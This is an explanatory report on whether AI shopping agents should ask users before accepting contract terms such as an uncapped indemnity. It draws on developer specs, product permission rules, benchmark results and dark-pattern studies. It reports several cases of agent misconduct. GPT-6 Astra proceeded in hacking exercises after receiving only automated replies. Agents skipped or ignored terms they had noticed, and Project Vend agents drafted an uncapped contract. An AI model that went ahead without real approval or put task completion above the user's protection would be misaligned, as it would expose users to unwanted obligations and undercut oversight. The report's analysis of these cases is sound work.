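OpenAI requires an agent working within the agreed scope to limit side effects, especially irreversible ones. One aim is to avoid "bad surprises", which OpenAI defines as unexpected, lasting harms from actions the user may not have meant to allow. A legal bill under an uncapped indemnity fits this definition well.

OpenAI's examples of side effects include spending money, sending emails, deleting files, changing outside documents, sharing sensitive data, expanding permissions and delegating to another agent, but they do not include accepting contract terms. The list is only illustrative, so the general rule still applies, though the omission may matter in practice. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on a model released that September, says that OpenAI teaches its models the Spec largely through worked examples. A model that has practised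 asking before it deletes files may not recognise that ticking a box to accept terms carries a similar risk.

Under the Spec, an agent should prefer actions that can be undone, ideally by the agent itself. In another example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The approved response is to show the user the list before unsubscribing, and to archive the emails so the user can recover them. A shopping agent could likewise prefer a one-off payment to a renewing plan. It could also read the terms on the last checkout page before placing the order. By this standard the captioning renewal is a modest risk, because the agent can cancel it, but neither the agent nor the user can undo the indemnity for a video the site has already published.

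Other parts of the Spec favour going ahead. The assistant should assume that users want what an average, reasonable person wants, and should avoid trivial questions. The first rule is better read as a reason to ask about the indemnity, because an average person would probably want to know that a $29 purchase carried unlimited liability before agreeing to it. Average people tick the box without reading the terms, which suggests that the agent should too, but they lack the time to read and an agent does not. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the model must balance limiting side effects against finishing the task quickly and effectively, so whether it asks about the indemnity depends on its own judgement.

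Contract terms also fit awkwardly into the Spec's treatment of web pages. To stop hidden instructions on a page from hijacking an agent, OpenAI gives text from outside sources no authority over the model unless someone with authority has delegated it. This works well against a page that tells the agent to forward the user's emails. Terms of service are different because any obligations they create fall on the user, whether or not the model treats the terms as instructions. An agent has to read them as information about the deal without obeying any commands they contain.

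OpenAI has updated the Spec twice since October 2025. It describes the December 2025 update as mainly about teenage users. The August 2026 update also dealt with false premises and with being clear about a model's limits. Both included small edits, but OpenAI's notes list no changes to the rules on scope or side effects.

### The cost of asking too often

OpenAI warns that a very narrow scope, with several confirmations for trivial actions, could get users into the habit of approving everything. Suppose a user reads nine out of ten questions when the agent sends two a week, but only three out of ten when it sends twenty. With twenty questions, the user reads more in total, six instead of about two, but is only a third as likely to read the one about an unlimited indemnity.

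An agent should therefore consider how much each question would help the user. If the user would forget to cancel the $240 captioning plan one time in four, a reminder that works could save $60 on average, which justifies a few seconds of attention. A question about which state's law governs the contract would almost never change the user's decision. The agent can also combine several points in one message, so that it interrupts the user only once and still gives them a real choice. For example, it could write, "This plan renews at $240 a year, but I can cancel the renewal now. You would also have to cover the company's legal costs without limit."

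Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also wants to avoid excessive caution. *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell and Carlsmith describe the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, treats being too unhelpful or cautious as a risk just as real as causing harm. An agent that rejected every captioning site with an indemnity in its terms might still have no captions by Sunday night, and the user would have lost the weekend to avoid a claim that probably would never have come.

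OpenAI sets a boundary that the agent may not cross, while Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. Rules are predictable and make violations easy to spot, but they can produce bad results in unforeseen situations. Askell and Carlsmith also worry about what a model learns from a narrow rule. If developers trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did not help the person, Claude might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. Training an agent to ask about every link to a set of terms could have a similar effect, because most of those questions would protect the developer more than the user.

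Askell and Carlsmith still support firm rules in three situations: when errors are severe, when the model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a rule would encourage people to manipulate the model. An uncapped indemnity arguably meets all three. The potential loss has no limit, and a model may misread the clause. A seller that knew agents relied on judgement could also try to manipulate them by describing the indemnity as "standard protection for our community". Anthropic's approach would therefore be consistent with a rule to ask before accepting any uncapped indemnity, but not with a rule to ask before accepting any terms at all.

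The constitution also covers how an agent should treat the seller. Claude acts on behalf of its "principals", who include the user and the developer of the product it runs in. It should give weight to other people's interests without acting for them. If a Claude-based agent tried to negotiate a $5,000 cap on the indemnity, it would represent the user but have to deal honestly with the captioning company. It could not solve the problem by accepting the terms under a false name.

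### What products actually block

Broad principles leave a lot to the model, so products add specific limits. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* covers an extension that lets Claude click and type in a user's browser. Users can choose from three modes:

- **Manually approve.** Claude asks for approval before it acts. In an older version of the side panel, the user approves a plan at the start, and Claude then works within it and checks again before sensitive steps.
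- **Automatically approve.** Claude works without asking about every step, but reviews each action for safety, blocks anything it finds unsafe and sometimes asks the user. This is the default in the newer side panel.
- **Skip all approvals.** Claude does not pause to ask, and nothing automatically checks what it does.

Two lists apply on top of these modes. Under the first, Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information into websites. The second prohibits it from making purchases or other financial transactions, creating accounts, or handling sensitive card or identity data. It also prohibits permanent deletions, investment advice and trades, changes to system files, downloads from untrusted sources, and following instructions found in emails or web content.

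Under these rules, the captioning agent could compare a dozen sites, but only the user could complete the checkout. This protects the user from accidental purchases but removes most of the convenience that people want from a shopping agent.

Neither list mentions accepting terms. The nearest item is "granting authorizations", which Anthropic does not define. It most naturally means letting one service access another, such as allowing an app to read a calendar, and could include an agreement to cover a company's legal costs only on a very broad reading. The automatic safety review does not clearly cover unfair contracts either, since Anthropic's examples of what it looks for are stolen data and malicious instructions.

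It is also unclear how the permission list fits with "Skip all approvals". The prohibitions can work in that mode, because Claude can refuse to buy something without asking anyone. But Anthropic states that Claude needs explicit permission for actions on the permission list in every mode, and also that Claude does not pause to ask in this one. The more specific rule probably prevails, so Claude still asks about these actions, but a user who chose the mode to avoid all interruptions could easily expect the opposite.

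OpenAI lets its agents go further. In September 2026 it launched "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and can handle recurring work and pass tasks to other agents. On 13 November it released ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot pay for things, to some American subscribers. According to *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of OpenAI's release notes, the user reviews the seller, items, total and card before each payment, then approves it with a fingerprint or face scan.

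For the captioning plan, that review would show the company's name, a month of captions, $29 and the user's card. OpenAI doesn't list the seller's terms among the details for review, so the user might approve the payment without learning about the renewal or the indemnity. The fingerprint proves who approved the payment, and a seller might later cite it as strong evidence that the user agreed to the whole contract. A dot could prevent this by describing unusual terms in the chat before it opens the payment screen.

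### How well agents follow the rules

Developers have tested whether their agents ask when they should. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) reported that an early version of ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI considered this an underestimate because of problems with the test. Two versions of an earlier agent, Operator, had scored 90.8% and 92.1%. The new agent scored 100% for completing financial transactions, which OpenAI treated as critical. It also had a "Watch Mode" for sensitive sites such as email and banking, which paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

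This kind of score counts only the times an agent should have asked but didn't. An agent that asked before every click would get 100%, even though its user would soon stop reading the questions. The score also depends on which actions the testers thought needed a question. If they didn't include accepting an indemnity, an agent could accept indemnities without asking and its score would not drop.

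The September 2026 tests measured harmful results instead. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions about when the model must get the user's approval. OpenAI reported these rates of unauthorised transactions:

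| Model | Without the confirmation policy | With the confirmation policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy cut the rate by about four fifths for GPT-5.6 Sol and by more than a third for GPT-6 Astra. With it, even GPT-5.6 Luna's rate came within about one percentage point of Astra's. Written instructions therefore seem to work well for transactions, and a developer could easily add a line about unlimited obligations. That line might be less effective, because a model can easily recognize a payment but has to read and understand the terms to find an indemnity. The policy also did not reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

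OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rates do not show how often agents make unauthorised purchases in ordinary use. They also cannot be compared with the 100% from 2025, which measured whether the agent asked, not the outcome. None of the categories in the newer test covers accepting contract terms, so an agent could make an authorised $29 purchase, accept terrible terms and still pass.

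Asking is also useless if the agent does not wait for an answer. The same system card includes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Astra worked on difficult simulated hacking exercises. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning showed it had recognised the messages as automated. These exercises were very different from shopping, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. But a shopping agent could similarly ask about an indemnity at 2 a.m. and receive an out-of-office reply. It should treat anything other than a clear answer from the user as a no.

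Outsiders can check only part of this. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released a public test of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. It has 596 short conversations, which another model grades, and GPT-5.4 Thinking complied in 87% of them. But the test does not yet cover agents, whose behaviour OpenAI measures internally. GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that the tests in OpenAI's report on an earlier coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex, did not clearly test whether the model paused for approval when it should. The Astra results partly fill that gap for purchases and messages. OpenAI describes the Spec as a target that its models do not yet fully meet.

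### Obligations that arrive without a payment

Most of these product rules depend on the type of action, such as buying, sending or deleting. They work when the risk comes from the action itself but fail when an ordinary click creates an open-ended obligation. Suppose the agent finds a free captioning site with the same uncapped indemnity as the $29 one. The agent would stay within the $40 limit and never reach a payment screen, but the user would face the same unlimited liability.

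| What the agent does | Claude in Chrome | ChatGPT Wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the $29 plan | Prohibited | The user approves the payment, but the listed details do not include the terms |
| Opens a free account with the same indemnity | Prohibited | Not involved, because there is no payment |
| Uploads the video to a free site that needs no account | Terms not listed, though the video might count as sensitive information | Not involved |
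| Clicks "I agree" to new terms on an existing account | Not listed, unless this counts as granting an authorisation | Not involved |

Anthropic's ban on creating accounts covers many free sign-ups, although it appears unrelated to contract terms. The real gaps are the cases in the last two rows. Manual approval could stop the agent in both, if the user noticed what the click meant. A dot might also ask because of its general confirmation policy. But in the more automatic modes, an agent could agree to new terms while doing something as routine as downloading last month's captions. As in the Cleo case, agreeing could send the user's existing claims to arbitration.

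The action-based rules also stop agents when there is little to discuss. Buying a $3 pack of batteries from a familiar shop triggers the same payment approval as signing up for a subscription with an unlimited indemnity. The user sees a similar screen each time and learns to approve it quickly.

Developers could add "accepting terms" to the actions that need permission, but the agent would then have to ask on almost every site. A rule based on what the terms contain would produce fewer and better questions. The agent could accept an ordinary returns policy without asking, but stop to ask about an uncapped indemnity on a free site. To do this, it must find the clause, understand how it interacts with the rest of the contract, and describe it accurately to a user who still reads its questions.

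## Can AI agents judge contract terms, and do people check when asked?

If agents judged contract terms well and users approved whatever their agents showed them, asking users would add nothing, and it would be better to let the agent decide. Researchers have good evidence on how little people read and a fair amount on how easily web pages mislead agents, but much less on whether an agent can tell a harmless clause from a dangerous one.

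### The case for letting the agent decide

People almost never read the terms they accept. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) followed the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies to test whether a minority of careful buyers keeps terms fair for everyone, because sellers do not want to lose them. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. That is probably too few to make it worthwhile for a company to offer better terms. Because the licence was easy to open, Bakos and colleagues concluded that the real obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding it.

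People miss even absurd terms. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited students to join a made-up social network called NameDrop. Its terms let it share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Sovern's *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network* reports that 98% of the 543 students missed these clauses. Fortune (2016) reports that 74% skipped the privacy policy.

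*Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (Arbel and Becher, 2022) proposes language models as a remedy. A model can read, explain and assess a contract, which removes most of the effort that Bakos and colleagues identified. Even an agent that noticed only half of all uncapped indemnities would notice far more of them than shoppers do, and it would not have to interrupt anyone about terms it judged harmless.

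Arbel and Becher also warn that sophisticated companies can learn to exploit a model whose workings nobody can inspect, and that judges might become less vigilant too early. If courts treated the agent's reading as the user's own, an agent that reads badly could also leave its user worse off than one that does not read at all.

Judging a contract takes three separate abilities. The agent has to find the clause, estimate what it could cost this user, and act on that estimate even when the price, the page's design or a deadline favors a different choice.

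### Finding the clause

In *How Smart Are Smart Readers?*, Arbel (2024) tested how well language models simplify consumer contracts and privacy policies. According to Public Citizen's *Arbel & Becher paper on the pluses and minuses*, the models cut the contracts' length by 49% and made them easier to read, but sometimes misread legal terms or left information out. Arbel concluded that the models could help with everyday transactions without replacing lawyers.

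A shortened contract is useful to a person, but its length doesn't show how many of the dangerous clauses it kept. If the captioning indemnity is one sentence in 6,000 words, a summary could omit it and still be accurate about everything else. The models in that test are old, and those available in late 2026 almost certainly make fewer such mistakes.

A test by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, more closely resembled the captioning purchase. They asked agents to subscribe to a content creator on a mock website that hid a data-sharing clause deep in a scrolling box of terms. The right response was to find the clause and abandon the subscription. Agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash all failed. Two commercial products, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, stopped to ask the user. Tang and colleagues attribute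 such pauses to built-in policies on sensitive actions, so both agents might have stopped at harmless terms too, and their pauses do not show that either had found the clause.

An agent may also skip the terms even when it is able to read them. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, quote the reasoning of an agent that they had warned about manipulative pages. On reaching the terms, it wrote, "Of course, nobody reads these, but I'll humor them," and then welcomed a button marked "TLDR: ACCEPT" because the button removed any need to read. Tang and colleagues suggest that such habits arise because agents learn from records of people using websites, and these records almost never show a careful person hesitating or scrolling back to check the fine print.

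A current model would probably find an uncapped indemnity in a contract if a user told it to look for one. A shopping agent is less certain to look when the user has only asked for captions.

### Estimating what the clause could cost this user

AI agents came close to accepting an open-ended obligation while running an experimental office shop for Anthropic. The agents, described in the company's *Project Vend* (2025), were Claude models, first Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The agent acting as chief executive called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. If the market price was higher, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if it was lower, the customer would pay the shop.

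The customer could lose at most $260, even if onions became free, while the shop's loss had no stated limit. The shop would owe $260 if onions rose to $1.30 a pound and $780 if they rose to $2.60. This takes only simple arithmetic to work out, but neither the chief executive nor the agent running the shop objected. They dropped the plan when another employee told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures, and the message cancelling it mentioned the regulations but not the missing cap.

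Having one agent supervise another generally did not help much. The chief executive agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots. Procedures worked better, and the shopkeeper's quotes became more realistic when Anthropic made it check costs and delivery times first. Developers could similarly require an agent to look for a cap before it accepts any promise to pay. However, the onion contract is a single episode from a shop that staff enjoyed trying to trick, and the models are more than a year old.

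Even an agent that understands a clause perfectly may not know enough about its user. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes beforehand, and nobody could step in once trading began. In the round that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already had. A captioning agent could know just as little about its user's video or insurance.

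Users may also be unable to tell how good their agent's judgement is. In parallel rounds, Anthropic gave some employees Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus paid $2.45 less as a buyer and got $2.68 more as a seller, when the median price was $12. Yet the employees rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. They could see the item and the price, but would find a bad indemnity much harder to notice because it has no effect until someone makes a claim.

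Neither experiment measured how accurately an agent estimates the cost of a legal clause. Their results do suggest that an agent should ask the user for missing facts before relying on its own estimate. A factual question such as "Does your video contain anyone else's music?" is easier to answer than one about indemnities.

### Acting on the estimate under pressure

Many websites steer visitors towards choices that suit the seller, using designs that researchers call dark patterns. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) tests agents on a set of mock websites called TrickyArena. It gives the example of a shop that adds services to a customer's cart in the hope that the customer will pay without noticing. A captioning site could use similar methods to rush an agent into accepting the site's indemnity clause.

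Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, tested five models on 45 shopping tasks, combining each task with seven different tricks. One trick added an item the user had not requested, such as a donation, to the cart. Another wrongly raised the checkout total by 20%. The models worked under two sets of instructions. One was a single sentence warning that websites might not be trustworthy. The other told them to check, before paying, that the cart held only what the user wanted and that the total added up. The table shows how often each model went ahead anyway in the runs that reached the trick.

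| Model | Extra item, short warning | Extra item, explicit rules | Inflated total, short warning | Inflated total, explicit rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 14% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 27% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 19% | 100% | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 100% | 26% | 100% | 83% |

The rules worked well against the extra item but poorly against the inflated total. GPT-5.1 overpaid every time, even though the page showed all the numbers and it had been instructed to compare them. It did better when Shi and colleagues raised the total by 50% or 100%. A rule about contract terms might have the same weakness. An agent could catch an indemnity stated in one sentence but miss how the clause on changes by notice affects the renewal price.

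The rules also lowered GPT-5.1's completion rate on the extra-item tasks, from 53% with the short warning to 9%, apparently because the model usually stopped instead of removing the item.

Agents did not always act on the problems they noticed. In tests by Tang and colleagues, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both noticed a pre-ticked box for consent to share the user's data, but left it ticked. One explained that it had nothing to do because the box was already ticked. Claude 3.7 also noticed a duplicate item in a cart and checked out anyway. Tang and colleagues conclude that agents put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user whenever protection takes extra steps. The captioning agent would have to restart its search if it left a site because of the site's indemnity.

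Cuvin and colleagues compared how dark patterns affect agents and people. They built 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. On the generated sites, the dark patterns worked on six agents 60% to 79% of the time, but on people only 31% of the time. Without the dark patterns, the agents completed nearly every task. The gap between agents and people was much smaller for designs that slip in costs or commitments, which are the most like contract terms. These worked on agents 50% to 86% of the time and on people 55% of the time, so the best agent, OpenAI's o3, did slightly better than the human average. People are good at ignoring countdowns and claims of popularity, but their performance on hidden commitments is a low standard for agents to meet.

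Cuvin and colleagues also found that more capable models could be more susceptible to dark patterns. As the Qwen-2.5 model grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the success rate of dark patterns rose from 39% to 74%. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer had a similar effect, though o3's results stayed flat. *Don't Click That* (2026) reports that stronger agents were more susceptible in TrickyArena too. This may partly be because weaker agents often fail before they reach the trick. The smallest Qwen model completed only 12% of its tasks, and in about half of its runs it neither finished the task nor fell for the trick.

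Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in September. Dark patterns worked on it in 29.5% of the TrickyArena tasks with a single trick, compared with an average of 41% for six earlier agents. They worked in 54.4% of tasks that combined several tricks, and in 37.5% of Shi and colleagues' shopping tasks. GPT-6 Astra may do better, since it made far fewer unauthorised transactions than Luna in OpenAI's own tests.

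Yang and colleagues then added a separate program called Veer, which checks each action before the agent takes it. Veer infers the user's permissions from their original request, and nothing on a web page can expand those permissions. If pressing "checkout" would also buy a warranty the site added, Veer removes the warranty, confirms that it is gone and lets the agent continue. With Veer, the three rates fell to 4.5%, 14.7% and 0.3%. The share of single-trick tasks that the agent finished safely rose from 60% to 85%.

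Veer could probably untick a renewal box, but the captioning indemnity has no box, so the agent can only accept it, ask or leave. Two of the tricks Shi and colleagues used, an inflated total and a link to the wrong site, are similar because their test defines no safe way to complete the purchase. The published percentages imply that the unprotected agent fell for these tricks in about 78 of the 90 cases and the protected agent in one. This is good evidence that an outside check can make an agent abandon a purchase. But Veer would first have to decide that "buy captioning software" does not permit an uncapped indemnity, which lawyers could dispute.

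A check can also be so strict that few people would keep using the agent. VIGIL, another defence in the same comparison, reduced the tricks' success rate on the shopping tasks from 37.5% to 9.5%, but it also reduced the rate of completed purchases from 47.6% to 10.2%.

Pressure can come from another agent instead of a page. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over 50 products, with five different budgets for the buyer. Buyers were told to reject any deal above their budget, but between 0.4% and 11.8% of deals exceeded it, depending on the model. When the seller used a strong model, buyers with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than a buyer with the same strong model. Some buyers revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the list price.

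Zhu and colleagues tested only prices, but agents could make similar mistakes with terms. An agent that tells the seller "my user will accept any standard terms" gives away its bargaining position, just as it would by revealing its budget, and the user may never find out.

Agents may not compare offers thoroughly either. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants and contractors. The best models came close to the ideal outcome, but only when the search for businesses worked perfectly. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so a quick response was 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality. An agent with this bias would take the first captioning site to answer instead of comparing a dozen sets of terms. Sellers would then gain more from answering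 quickly than from removing a bad clause, and the market would still lack the careful minority that Bakos and colleagues looked for.

### Whether people catch what the agent misses

Tang and colleagues also studied human supervision. They recruited 22 people, who each did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing another eight. Participants could let a recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the rest if they disagreed with the agent. Supervision raised the rate of avoiding the dark pattern in 10 of the 16 tasks, made no difference in four and lowered it in two. For the pre-ticked box, the rate rose from 33% to 80%.

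It helped much less with the clause hidden in the terms, which 20% of people avoided when working alone and 33% avoided when supervising an agent. Each figure comes from about 11 people, so the difference is roughly two people and could easily be chance. Most supervisors let the agent accept the clause.

The improvement on other tasks came largely from caution. Participants often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms, even if they had not spotted the trick. They seem to have expected the agent to read more carefully than most people do. They also nearly always looked at the agent's action when it explicitly asked them to confirm, which is a reason for agents to ask.

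But supervising the agent narrowed participants' attention. They reported noticing no manipulation after 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of the tasks they did alone. One said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made its choices. Tang and colleagues warn that confirmations without evidence become "blind approvals", and recommend that agents show what they inspected and what they found suspicious.

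The study could not measure approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests automatically that OpenAI has warned about. The sessions lasted about an hour, the money was not real, and participants supervised only eight tasks. Someone with a shopping agent might see that many requests in a week.

Like an agent's question, a link to the terms is a request for approval, and people have seen thousands of such links. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch found that their participants regarded policies as a nuisance, and that those who felt overloaded with information were less likely to read the terms. If an agent's questions become as routine as those links, users may well treat them the same way.

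To save consumers' attention, *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes that sellers should be able to enforce unexpected, unfavourable terms only if they disclose them in a standard warning box. The box would have to leave out terms that meet or exceed what consumers expect and list the rest in order of importance to consumers. An agent could use the same rule to choose and order its questions. The captioning agent would mention the indemnity first and the renewal second. This requires knowing reliably what users expect, which sellers or developers could learn by surveying them.

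### Experiments that would settle the question

A test of agents could use realistic checkouts whose linked terms are identical except for the indemnity, which would be absent, capped at $5,000 or uncapped. One user would upload home videos and another a film with commercial music. Researchers would separately measure whether the agent could quote the clause afterwards, how closely its estimate of the risk for each user matched those of experienced lawyers, and whether it accepted, asked the user or left when the site was $10 cheaper or showed a countdown.

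Finding, judging and acting on clauses should be scored separately because errors at each step multiply. Suppose an agent finds 95% of the dangerous clauses, judges 80% of those correctly, and acts properly on 60% of the ones it judges correctly. It then handles only 46% of the dangerous clauses well, and finding every one would raise that to only 48%. The developer would help more by adding an outside check like Veer. The test would also need many harmless terms to identify agents that ask every time.

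A test of whether people check when asked would have to run for months. Researchers could randomly assign several hundred volunteers a shopping agent that asks about two questions a week, one that asks about twenty, or one that decides alone. At some point, each agent would encounter an uncapped indemnity on a test site where nobody could enforce it. The researchers would record which users or agents accepted it, then explain the clause to each person in plain words and ask whether they would have agreed. If people who were asked twenty questions a week approved the indemnity as often as the agents deciding alone accepted it, the extra questions would have taken up their time without protecting them.

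## Recording what the user allowed and what the agent accepted

A limit protects the captioning user better if it still works when the agent misreads a clause or gives in to a countdown timer. Several companies have built shared technical standards for enforcing such limits. The user's limits go into a signed digital record called a mandate, and software run by the seller or a payment company rejects any order outside them. These standards have many fields for money but almost none for legal terms.

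### How a signed mandate works

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) proposed that users sign a "delegation token" for each agent. The token identifies the user and the agent, sets out what the agent may do, and expires or can be revoked. A website checks it before letting the agent act. South and colleagues considered plain-language instructions too unreliable to use alone, because phrases such as "sensitive data" are ambiguous and an attacker can trick a model into widening its own permissions. They would have a model turn the user's instructions into exact rules, which the user then reviews. Exact rules work well for resources such as folders and websites, but less well for open-ended tasks such as judging a contract.

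Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, applies a similar idea to shopping. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for secure logins. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the captioning purchase would work like this if the user were away at checkout:

1. The agent repeats the request back to the user and drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate lists acceptable products and sellers, and the payment mandate limits money and dates.
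2. A trusted screen shows these limits to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint or similar check. The screen must run on ordinary code, not a language model. Approval creates a digital signature, which stops matching if anyone alters the limits.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the seller signs a record of the items and price.
4. The agent signs a final version of both mandates for this order and sends them with the user's signed limits.
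5. The seller checks the order against the checkout mandate, and the company that supplies the card details checks the payment mandate. Each must return an error if its check fails.
6. The seller and its payment processor issue signed receipts, which both sides can use as evidence in a dispute.

A seller that is unsure whether an order fits the limits can also ask the user to approve it. But in one version of the scheme, the agent's provider signs with its own key instead of the user signing. This signature proves only that the provider vouched for the user's approval, so it is weak evidence if the user and the provider later disagree about the instruction.

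### Limits on money and limits on terms

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines ten kinds of limit, which cover the payment amount, total budget, payment frequency, payment method, payment service, permitted sellers, permitted payees, products, payment dates, and a link between the two mandates. None covers legal terms. The frequency limit comes closest, since a user can allow, say, 12 monthly payments, but it restricts how often the agent may reuse the permission to pay, not whether the contract renews.

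The record that the seller signs can include some legal terms. In a sample order for a $199 pair of trainers, it includes "30-day returns". None of the ten limits would let a user require a return period of that length.

Other standards mostly link to the terms. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, developed by OpenAI and Stripe, has links for terms of use, privacy and returns, according to *ACP Integration*, a guide from the Legal Context Protocol, a newer project described below. The guide warns that these links do not guarantee that the document stays the same. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* requires the checkout mandate to contain the seller's full checkout response. In Shopify's sample order, that response gives only a web address for the terms, so a signature would fix the address but not the wording of the terms. UCP states that the payment mandate "protects funds" while the checkout mandate "protects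 business". The checkout mandate gives the seller evidence that the buyer authorised the order, whatever terms came with it.

The card networks focus on money too. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* announces a specification of the same name, developed with Google and published for anyone to use. The user signs limits on amount, type of seller, time and place. If the agent is to act alone, these limits last between 24 hours and 30 days. Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent*, a copy of the project's documentation, explains that software can enforce numerical limits, while descriptive fields only provide information. A ban on unlimited indemnities would have to go in a descriptive field, as in OpenAI's sample record.

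Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* help sellers tell approved agents from malicious bots. A related product records what the customer asked for. The examples in Visa's *Intelligent Commerce* include requests for school supplies for under $100 and size 10.5 running shoes for up to $150. Neither request includes contract terms, and real customers probably won't mention them either unless the software asks.

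### The Legal Context Protocol

The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers disputes outside court, and Integra Ledger, a blockchain company, launched the Legal Context Protocol on 24 June 2026. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* presents it as the missing record of which terms governed a deal. Google, IBM, Circle and Wayfair were among the founding contributors.

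A seller adopts the Legal Context Protocol by placing a small file called legal-context.json at a fixed location on its website. Under the protocol's *The Standard*, the file needs only one field, the address of a downloadable document containing the seller's terms. Sellers can add three further levels of proof, and the protocol's *Appendix A* illustrates each with a company buying an online service.

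| Level | What the seller publishes | What the record can prove | Example purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The address of the terms | Little, unless someone saved a copy | A single request costing up to $10 |
| 2 | A fingerprint of the terms | The exact wording on offer | A recurring plan of up to $5,000 a month |
| 3 | A requirement for signed acceptance | That the buyer's key signed that wording, and when | A commitment to spend $25,000 a year |
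| 4 | A dispute method, jurisdiction and contacts | How and where the parties agreed to settle disputes | A commitment for which the buyer wants formal recourse |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from the document. Changing even a comma changes the code. Before paying, the agent downloads the terms, calculates the code and compares it with the one in the seller's offer. The receipt repeats the code, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If they later disagree about the wording, either can recalculate the code and show which version matches the receipt.

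The Legal Context Protocol's specification does not require agents to pause high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves, although PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reported that the protocol does this. The pause comes from a "buyer policy", a private set of limits that buyers may give their own agents. The protocol's *Buyer Policy* describes the whole subject as advisory. It suggests asking a person about purchases above a chosen price, first-time sellers, and unfamiliar jurisdictions or dispute bodies, but a "supervisor agent" may approve instead. In the company example, the $25,000 commitment pauses only because the buyer had set a $10,000 threshold.

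These pages come from draft version 1.4, which predates the launch, so the wording may have changed. But the American Arbitration Association also said at the launch that the protocol is "not a checkpoint in the transaction" and does not slow or block a deal. The press report is therefore right only about buyers who have set up such a policy, and a deal for a captioning user whose agent has no policy would go ahead without a pause.

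### Whether better proof protects users

The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 1* states that "Proceeding constitutes consent". Under this rule, an agent that can find the terms and goes on to buy has accepted them, a process the draft compares to browsewrap and clickwrap. The quoted statement is too strong as a general statement of law. The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* concedes that no binding authority decides whether an agent's purchase at this level binds its user. A fixed file location makes terms easier for software to find, but it cannot settle whether notice to the agent counts as notice to the user.

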